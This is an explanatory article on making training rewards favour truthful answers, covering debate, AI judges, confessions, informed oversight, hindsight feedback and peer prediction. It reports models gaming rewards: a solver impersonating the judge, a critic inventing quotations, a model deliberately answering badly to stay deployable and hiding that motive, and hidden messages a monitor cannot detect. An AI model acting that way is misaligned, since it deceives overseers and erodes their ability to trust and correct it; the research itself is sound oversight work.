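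Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. It learned to add comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and late in training nearly every answer contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent. Training with a critic brought accuracy to a similar peak even when the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong final answers, so giving the correct answer was usually the solver's easiest way to win.

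The critic, by contrast, received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations and errors. In early runs without a word limit, it won nearly every exchange by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit is one such restriction, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

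They also used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which gave it an incentive to be honest, but it improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore learn to recognize a wrong solution without becoming good at convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were hard to change or noisy. This weakens the case for assuming that lies are easy to refute, at least with such a judge.

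Guan and Hou tested a version of debate that theorists designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. A "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim for which it rates the estimator's probability as least accurate, and the process repeats until an outside model can check what is left. In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate, a prover with a false claim loses on average. Guan and Hou trained both models on questions about long passages, using the Brier score for the estimator and reinforcement learning for the prover. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

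Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what is optimal in the game and what training produces, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But both players started from a 1-billion-parameter model and trained for at most 100 rounds, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether larger models would fail in the same way.

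## AI judges and what they know

Many of the judges in these debates were language models, and so are the evaluators behind many preference rewards. An AI judge is trained on far more text than any rater has read, and it can probably identify the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains as a myth. The reward it gives can depend on the facts only through its training, the content of the answer, and whatever the developer adds to its prompt. If none of these sources shows whether a museum opens on Mondays, an AI judge is no better able to check the answer than a rater who hasn't seen the museum's website.

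### What the judge has to go on

In a pairwise comparison, the judge usually sees only the question and the two answers. A prompt reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025) lists accuracy as one of six criteria for the judge to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. If one answer says that a museum opens on Mondays and the other says that it doesn't, the judge can infer that one is wrong, but it needs its own knowledge to tell which.

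A judge that scores each answer separately doesn't even have that clue. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. The scores changed from one run to the next and clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation. A true answer and a false one can easily get the same score.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria. How much factual information the rubric contains depends on who writes it. The criterion "the answer is accurate" provides none, whereas "the answer mentions that scans show activity throughout the brain" includes the fact the judge should look for. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), some health applications already use models to grade answers against criteria that experts wrote.

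A reference answer gives the judge the most information. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three judges from different developers the case, a reference solution and the essay to grade, and takes the median of their scores. It also tests how the judges use the scale by having them grade the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case.

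### Grading questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200. Three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

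In the pairwise test, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first number in each cell is for questions the judge had answered correctly itself, and the second is for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
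|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had itself answered incorrectly. If we ignore ties, GPT-4o's 0.30 means it picked the correct answer about 65 percent of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to its picks would score the correct answer only 0.62 higher. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 91 percent of the time, which would widen the gap to about 2.4.

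Missing knowledge was probably the main problem, since the human-written reference restored most of the agreement, though questions that a model gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons. Having the judge write its own reference first helped on questions it could answer but mostly hurt on the others, where the reference repeated its mistake. These judges date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones can answer more questions, which makes them useful for grading more questions, but a model in training may be able to answer more too.

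The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average agreement with the human verdicts was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges a reference with a deliberate error, because the judges rejected many correct answers. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause such a drop. Faulty references also occur by accident, and 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

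Some judges disregarded reference answers that were wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and telling the judges to grade by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original references 98.5 percent of the time but the random replacements only 49.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference exactly.

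Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation that persists in larger models. But their figures show smaller drops for models that reason before answering. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6 to 49.3 percent, while the version trained to reason fell only from 99.0 to 85.2 percent.

This experiment counts overruling a false reference as a mistake, but in training it would protect true answers. The harm to a developer comes when a judge overrules a true reference in favor of its own false answer. On questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, however, it graded about as accurately by that reference as by its own answer. That fits the table above, where judges made good use of references that contradicted their answers. A judge that strongly favored a popular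 myth might be harder to correct, since the judges also followed false references less often when these named famous people.

A reference answer helps an AI judge most when a question has one acceptable answer. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones) was 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. For summaries, where many texts are acceptable, a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors, though this result depended on how the researchers scored it.

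A judge can also reject a true answer because it isn't specific enough. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, an AI judge rejected 15 percent of the answers that people accepted but accepted only 3 percent of those that people rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but short on detail. A reward based on such judgments can therefore favor an answer that adds an uncertain detail over one that states only the general rule.

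### Errors that judges share

Suppose a judge without a reference answer rewards whichever answer to the brain question it rates as correct, and the answering model can predict the judge's verdict. The correct answer to the brain question is "no".

| Answering model believes | Judge believes | Answer with the higher reward | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
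| Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The reward favours a lie when the judge believes a myth that the model being trained does not. If both believe it, the reward favours an honest but false answer, and the developer cannot detect the error from the reward or the judge's explanation. Models trained on much of the same text can easily share such beliefs. A judge also trained on human verdicts inherits the raters' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

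*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by having models grade one another without an answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was largest for models from the same developer or family. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves. A developer who trains a strong model on a weaker judge's verdicts would therefore penalize the model for some correct answers that the judge gets wrong.

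An obvious remedy is to ask several judges. If nine judges each err on 20 percent of questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2 percent. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 20 percent. For judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that k of them are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

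*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Judges from different developers also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that varying the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. Judges can share errors even when they are given written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts on a health benchmark by a model built to choose among fixed options. Three language models judging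 the same items repeated its error in 55.8 percent of their verdicts, versus the 27.5 percent expected if errors were independent. Taking the median of three judges, as *GPBam* does, limits the influence of one unusual judge but not of an error that two of them share.

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or were given their own as the reference. A human-written reference narrowed the gap. Some of this is probably the shared error again, since a model that got a question wrong will tend to judge its own answer correct. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and not only to which family of models wrote it, so using a judge from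 another developer might not remove the preference.

### Agreement with people and resistance to manipulation

Developers often choose an automatic judge by how well its scores match human ratings. Xu, Lu and colleagues call this match statistical alignment in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026). They argue that a score used as a training target also needs strategic alignment, which means that it falls when an answer loses relevant information and doesn't rise when someone rewrites the answer without adding any.

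The researchers compared scoring methods on seven datasets. Three contain peer reviews, one from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference and two from peer grading. Two contain summaries, and two contain answers to questions, with one of these last two covering medical questions. Every method compared a text with at least one reference. Four of the datasets include numerical human ratings, which the researchers used to measure statistical alignment.

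For strategic alignment, they changed the texts and scored them again. Six changes remove or corrupt information:

- replacing the text with a response to a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps
- writing a new text from limited context, such as a paper's abstract
- cutting the text to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict

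A method passes one of these degradation tests if its average score falls by a statistically significant amount. Six other changes are manipulations, meant to raise the score without adding content. They rephrase the text, append empty filler, or make its claims more positive, more negative, more hedged or as strong as possible. A method passes a manipulation test if its average score doesn't rise significantly. Not every change makes sense for every dataset, which left 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests.

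| Scoring method | Average correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information, word probabilities | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information, statement by statement | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
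| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

The AI judges agreed most closely with people but failed most of the manipulation tests, even though they had references. Stating every claim in its strongest form raised their scores in 19 of 20 tests, but plain rephrasing also raised them in 22 of 28, and hedging the claims usually did too. A language model did the rewriting, so the judges may have scored its prose higher rather than rewarded overconfidence.

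Some failures were small. When Xu and colleagues rephrased the conference reviews, the average score Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them rose by a quarter of a standard deviation. But its scores for the medical answers rose by 1.18 standard deviations when a language model wrote new answers from limited context. The researchers count this as a failure to notice lost information, though a capable model may know enough medicine to improve on the original answer.

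The last three methods in the table estimate mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. A result called the data-processing inequality makes it attractive as a reward. Let X be an answer, Y the reference and σ(X) a rewritten answer. If the rewriting uses nothing further about Y, then

$$I(\sigma(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

so rewriting can't increase the information that the answer shares with the reference.

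Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for ordinary text, so the methods approximate it. The statement-by-statement version splits the reference into separate claims and asks an AI judge whether the answer supports each one. It then does the same with references for unrelated tasks and subtracts:

$$\text{score}=\text{share supported in the right reference}-\text{average share supported in unrelated ones}$$

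If an answer about a museum supports three of the four claims in its own reference, and on average a quarter of the claims in references about other museums, its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Adding a remark that fits any museum tends to raise both shares, so it adds little to the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when it scored answers directly, but none when it was the judge in this method. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from asking it a narrower question.

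A score that barely responds to anything would also pass every manipulation test. This may explain the results of the whole-text version, which missed 15 of the 37 degradations, but it can't explain those of the statement-by-statement version, which missed only three.

The guarantee for the approximate score is weaker than the inequality. If the score is off by at most ε on average, both for the original answers and for every kind of rewriting, rewriting can raise it by at most 2ε. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition, because a model in training may find rewritings that the judge has never seen. They tested fixed changes and didn't train a model against any of the scores. The theory also assumes that the answer and the reference are independent given the task. A model that has seen the reference can copy it and score well without knowing anything.

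Even if these assumptions hold, an answer can share information with a reference without being true. If the reference repeats the brain myth, an answer that repeats it too gets the higher score. Schemes that score models by their agreement with peer models have a similar weakness. Exact mutual information also doesn't distinguish truth from systematic reversal, because a model that always called open museums closed and closed ones open would reveal as much about the references as a truthful one would. The statement-by-statement score avoids this by checking whether the answer supports each claim. It fell whenever the researchers reversed a review's verdict, while the whole-text score missed the reversal in two of the three review datasets.

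### A separate reward for confessing

A developer can also leave the reward for the answer as it is and ask the model afterwards what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers and then writes a report called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. An AI judge scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

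Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, set out the incentive argument. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge. Training then favours the trick. Suppose too that a false denial in the confession would fool the judge half the time. The model still does best by confessing if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, which should be easy because the model can show how the trick works. In general, confessing pays when

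$$P(\text{judge rewards a true admission})>P(\text{judge rewards a false denial})$$

A model that did follow its instructions must likewise do better by reporting this than by inventing a failure.

The confession identifies the fault, so the judge only has to check it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, and a judge that counts badly may accept it. In its confession, the model then writes that the sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words. The judge can check that one sentence more easily than the whole letter.

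Barak and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards on tasks of this kind. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failures in the answers, while the model came to confess nearly all of them. A model that always confessed would do just as well on its failures, so accuracy also matters when the model has followed the instructions. They report that accuracy was high in those cases too, and higher for the confessions than for the judge's verdicts on the answers.

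In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of failures it didn't confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke them in half the cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to confusion, for example when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The model's report is then honest but wrong, as it would be if the model and its judge shared a false belief.

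The judge must be able to check the evidence in a confession, but it doesn't need an answer key. If a model claims to have read a museum's website, a judge that sees the model's full record can check whether it did. The judge can also check the record if the model read the website, believed the museum was closed and told the user it was open. But if the model relied on memory, the judge has no independent evidence of what it believed, so a true admission and a false one might look the same.

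One result from a later version of the training suggests a similar difficulty with motives. In one test, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50 percent, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training, although they improved on most others. When Barak and colleagues read the failed cases, they found that the model usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit, a motive that is much harder for a judge to verify than the wrong answers themselves.

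## What a rater must know for reward and truth to coincide

References, critics and confessions all work by giving an evaluator more to go on. How much she needs depends on what the answering model believes. Suppose the model can give several plain answers to a question, and a* is the one it thinks most likely to be true. The reward favours honesty on this question if, for every other answer a,

$$\mathbb{E}[r(a^*)] > \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

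The expectation uses the model's own beliefs about the fact and about how evaluators choose. The reward is incentive-compatible for plain answers if this condition holds whatever the model believes about the fact. Evaluators can meet the condition without being right about every question, as long as the model can't expect a higher reward for saying something it doesn't believe.

### A rater who knows the answer and puts truth first

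The most demanding way to meet the condition is to find raters who know the answer and always pick a true answer over a false one. Style, length and agreeableness then affect only their choices between equally true answers.

Knowing the answer isn't enough if truth is one consideration among several. Suppose a user says he believes the brain myth, and the raters know better. Being true adds t to an answer's score, and agreeing with the user adds s. A model that gives "no" a probability p expects a score of tp if it says "no" and t(1 − p) + s if it says "yes". Saying "no" is better only if

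$$p > \frac12 + \frac{s}{2t}$$

If truth adds t = 2 to the reward and agreement adds s = 0.5, contradicting the user has a higher expected reward than agreeing only when the model assigns a probability above 62.5 percent to the user being wrong. With t = 1 and s = 0.8, the threshold is 90 percent. If agreement adds more than truth does, agreeing has the higher expected reward even when the model assigns a probability of 100 percent to the user being wrong.

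Few raters seem to give truth this kind of priority. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues penalized refusals more than factual errors, and the raters studied by Sharma and colleagues rewarded agreement as well as truthfulness.

Giving evaluators the facts is easier than changing what they value. Reference answers help AI judges grade questions they can't answer themselves. In the repaired QuALITY experiment, accuracy rose along with the reward when both models could read the whole passage.

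### Random and predictable mistakes

Raters can also make many mistakes without giving the model a reason to lie. Suppose each rater has a 30 percent chance of picking the false answer, whichever answer is false and however the model words it. The true answer wins 70 percent of comparisons, so a fitted reward puts it log(70/30), or 0.85, ahead. A model that gives "yes" a probability p expects "yes" to lead by

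$$0.85\,(2p-1)$$

which is positive exactly when p is above one half. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it believes.

Training then amplifies the true answer's lead, as it did the myth's in earlier examples. If the starting model gives the true answer half the time, that share rises to 70 percent at β = 1 and to 98.6 percent at β = 5. Even with an error rate of 45 percent, the true answer's reward is still 0.20 higher, though the developer needs more comparisons to measure such a small lead.

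A second group of raters makes most of its mistakes on popular myths. These raters pick the true answer 90 percent of the time on 75 questions out of 100, but only 10 percent of the time on the other 25. Their overall accuracy is 70 percent, the same as the first group's. But the reward for the true answer is 2.20 higher than for the false one on the 75 questions and 2.20 lower on the 25. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of question gets the highest reward by giving the true answer on the 75 and repeating the myth on the 25.

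If the model can't distinguish questions that involve a myth from those that don't, the true answer's expected lead is 0.75 × 2.20 − 0.25 × 2.20, or 1.10, on any question, so true answers again have the higher expected reward. The damage therefore comes from rater mistakes that the model can predict. But the model may learn to identify the myth questions during training, because the rewards show which true answers score badly.

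A developer who knows only that raters are right 70 percent of the time can't tell the two groups apart. With an answer key for a sample of questions, he could train a model to predict where the raters go wrong. If that model succeeds, the answering model could probably learn to predict the errors too, but a failure wouldn't rule this out, since a more capable model might still succeed.

Random mistakes can also make a reward favor false answers if they are more common for one answer than for another. Suppose raters pick the true answer 90 percent of the time when a museum opens on Mondays, but only 60 percent of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because "open" is better news. "Open" then leads by 2.20 in reward when it is true, and "closed" leads by only 0.41 when it is true. If a model assigns "open" a probability of 20 percent, the expected lead for "open" is still about 0.1, so answering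 "open" maximizes expected reward even though "closed" is more probable by the model's own estimate. The reward is therefore not incentive-compatible, even though raters are right more often than not in both cases.

Rater error distorts stated probabilities even more easily. Suppose a developer scores them with the quadratic rule against the verdict of a rater who is wrong 30 percent of the time. The model then scores best by stating the probability that the rater will say "yes". If the model is 90 percent sure that "yes" is correct, it should state 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent. A developer who knew the exact error rate could convert the 66 back into 90.

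### Informed oversight

Whether a model can predict an evaluator's mistakes depends on what each of them knows. Researchers call the resulting problem informed oversight, after a blog post by Paul Christiano. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong overseer who rewards a weaker agent. The overseer's evaluation B(y) of an output y has to be an "efficient estimate" of its real value U(y) relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict which outputs she overrates or underrates. In symbols, the agent's expectation

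$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\,B(y)-U(y)\,]$$

must be the same for every output it could produce. Maximizing the evaluation is then the same as maximizing the value the agent expects. For a plain factual answer, we can set U to 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, so the agent does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely.

The condition can fail because the model learns something, even if the rater's judgement doesn't change. Suppose a rater is judging whether a museum is open on Mondays, and she knows only that 80 percent of museums close that day. She rates "closed" at 0.8 and "open" at 0.2. Given only the same statistic, a model would predict that both ratings are right on average. After reading a website showing that this museum is open, it would predict that she underrates "open" by 0.8 and overrates "closed" by 0.8. As a model learns more through training or tools,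 its rater has to learn the relevant facts too.

A rater can be better at a task than the agent and still be unable to tell whether the agent's answer is correct. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits part of its completed grid. The rater is better at Sudoku and can find solutions herself, but most of them don't match the agent's fragment. She may be unable to tell whether the fragment belongs to any complete solution, while the agent knows it does because it took the fragment from one.

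Another example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The overseer wants strings that the function produces from inputs beginning with 111. The agent can choose such an input and compute the string, but the overseer can't recover the input, however clever she is. In a third example, pictures of cats may contain hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect the messages, she has to give every picture the same score.

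A commenter on the page points out that these cases differ in what the agent could prove. The Sudoku player can hand in the whole grid, and the agent with the one-way function can reveal its input, so the overseer can refuse to reward outputs without such evidence. But there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message, only that it does contain one. Factual answers vary in the same way. A model can link to the page that gives a museum's opening hours, but it can't show in a few lines that no good study contradicts its claim. Someone has to look for such a study, which is the critic's job in a debate.

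Some facts may be even harder to check. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. A developer can check those predictions against what she says. The model might also represent what Alice is thinking, but the developer can't check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. A reward for such answers can depend only on whether they seem plausible.

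One remedy is to let the overseer read the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, so that she has the same information as the agent. Arbital notes that she would then have to understand something about how the agent thinks. The reasoning she reads would also have to be the reasoning that produced the answer.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a way to deter an agent from deception even when its overseer usually misses it. The developer needs a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose concealed information. The overseer draws a hint at random and will seldom get the right one, so the developer sets the penalty in inverse proportion to her chance of catching the agent. If a lie gains 1 point and she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting it, any penalty above 1,000 points means that lying loses points on average.

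This works only if the agent takes the rare penalty into account, as Saunders assumes. A model in training might tell a lie hundreds of times without receiving the penalty once. Ordinary comparisons can't impose such a penalty, because a rater who detects the lie in one comparison out of 1,000 can change only that one pick. The developer would have to subtract the penalty from the fitted reward in a separate step.

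### Feedback after the consequences

An overseer who can't judge an answer now may be able to judge it later. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject it and permanently give up many things the system could do.

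In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback is more reliable when raters see the consequences of advice before judging it. They trained chatbots to advise customers in simulated shops. Each customer chose among three products and had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service.

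With immediate feedback, the simulated customer picked a shop before finding out whether the product met the requirement. With "partial hindsight", it found this out before picking, but only for the product it had bought. Each kind of feedback provided 10,000 training comparisons. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

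| Feedback used in training | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet satisfaction was close to its maximum. The customers' error was predictable because they couldn't see the table of features. They were reliably pleased to hear that a product had the feature they wanted, whether or not it was true.

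The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of these scenarios. Each person received a requirement, questioned a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and they could return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
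| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. Ratings collected before then would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot.

Hindsight training on shopping also seems to have helped on other tasks. On a set of tests that check for invented facts, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The models tested are small by current standards, and another model provided their training feedback. But in a separate check, that model chose the same shop as the majority of people in all ten scenarios.

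Waiting for real consequences can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. A customer's expectations depend on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can raise them by lying. The simulator works out what happens after a purchase without using the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can change the outcome of buying a given product. Their results support this, since using the chatbot's own model as the simulator made the simulated outcomes less accurate but still gave a positive utility.

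By this argument, the model has no incentive to manipulate the forecast, but a wrong simulation can still reward a false answer. Suppose a simulator always shows museums as closed on Mondays. The simulated visitor will then approve of "closed" even when the museum is open, and a model that can predict this gets the most reward by saying "closed". The answering model must therefore be unable to predict the simulator's mistakes, just as it must be unable to predict a rater's.

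The simulation also has to run long enough to show what matters. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It assumes that the steps shown are accurate and that distant consequences matter little. A false belief that causes trouble only decades later would hardly count.

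Raters with hindsight also miss anything that the consequences don't reveal. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at 950 and 770 dollars, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the 950-dollar one did. The customer bought it, and would learn that it met the requirement but not that the cheaper one did too. Her feedback therefore wouldn't show that the true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. Training that revealed all the products' features could have caught this, but real customers rarely find out about the products they didn't buy.

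### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does without an informed evaluator. It pays a model for an answer that helps to predict what other models will answer. The Bayesian truth serum is one such scheme, designed for people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply another to language models. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question separately. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after it reads the source's answer. The source's score is

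$$\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log P(\text{target's answer})$$

Every model takes a turn as the source and as the target. A logarithmic scoring rule can reward the expert for accurate probabilities, so the expert also has a reason to be honest.

Suppose 20 percent of museums open on Mondays, and the source has read the website of the museum being asked about. The target seldom reads websites. It says "open" for 30 percent of the museums that are open on Mondays and for 1 percent of those that are closed. The expert knows these rates but nothing about this museum. Before reading the source's answer, the expert gives a 6.8 percent chance that the target will say "open". This rises to 30 percent if the source says "open" and falls to 1 percent if the source says "closed". The table shows the source's expected score.

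| The source says | Website shows "open" | Website shows "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Open" | +0.24 | −0.27 |
| "Closed" | −0.53 | +0.04 |

The source does best by reporting what it read, although the target will probably say "closed" even when the museum is open. A reward for agreeing with the target would favour "closed" in both cases. Peer prediction gives a large reward for an unexpected answer when the target confirms it, which outweighs the smaller, more frequent losses when it doesn't.

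In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also criticize rewarding agreement, because two models can settle on the same false answer. Their alternative rewards AI judges that label answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges and each batch of answers, the developer counts how often both chose "correct" (a), both chose "incorrect" (d), or they disagreed in either direction (b and c). The reward is ad − bc for one batch multiplied by ad − bc for another. Two judges who approve every answer always agree but get no reward, because b, c and d are all zero.

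Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no strategy pays a judge more than honesty, whatever the other judges do, though some strategies can pay the same. If two honest judges approve five answers and reject five in each batch, each earns 25 × 25, or 625. If one of them reverses every label, each earns (−25) × (−25), which is also 625, so we can't tell from the payment alone which label means "correct".

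The theorem that Qiu and colleagues adopt from earlier work is weaker in one respect, because it shows that honesty is the best policy only if the other models are honest too. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. When all the models are honest, a source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and altering its answer cannot increase that. The theorem covers any finite set of answers, so it applies to percentages as well as "yes" and "no".

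It also assumes a common prior, which means that all the models and experts start with the same probability for every combination of answers. In the example, the source, target and expert all start with the correct probability that the target answers "open" for each kind of museum. If the expert wrongly treated the two models' answers as unrelated, every answer would score zero. Models trained on different data won't match this closely, and Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic.

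They prove a second theorem without it. If the models' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population and don't differ too widely, honesty is nearly the best policy when both groups are large, but the required size can be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, priors differ by at most a factor of about 2.7, and answers are related to one another by at most the same factor. The formula then requires nearly 1,500 models and as many experts to guarantee with 95 percent probability that lying gains no more than 0.1 points.

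The main experiment used only four models and one expert, so this guarantee alone does not explain its success. The four models were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a 135-million-parameter model. The researchers first trained a copy of Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, with no answer key, to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge did.

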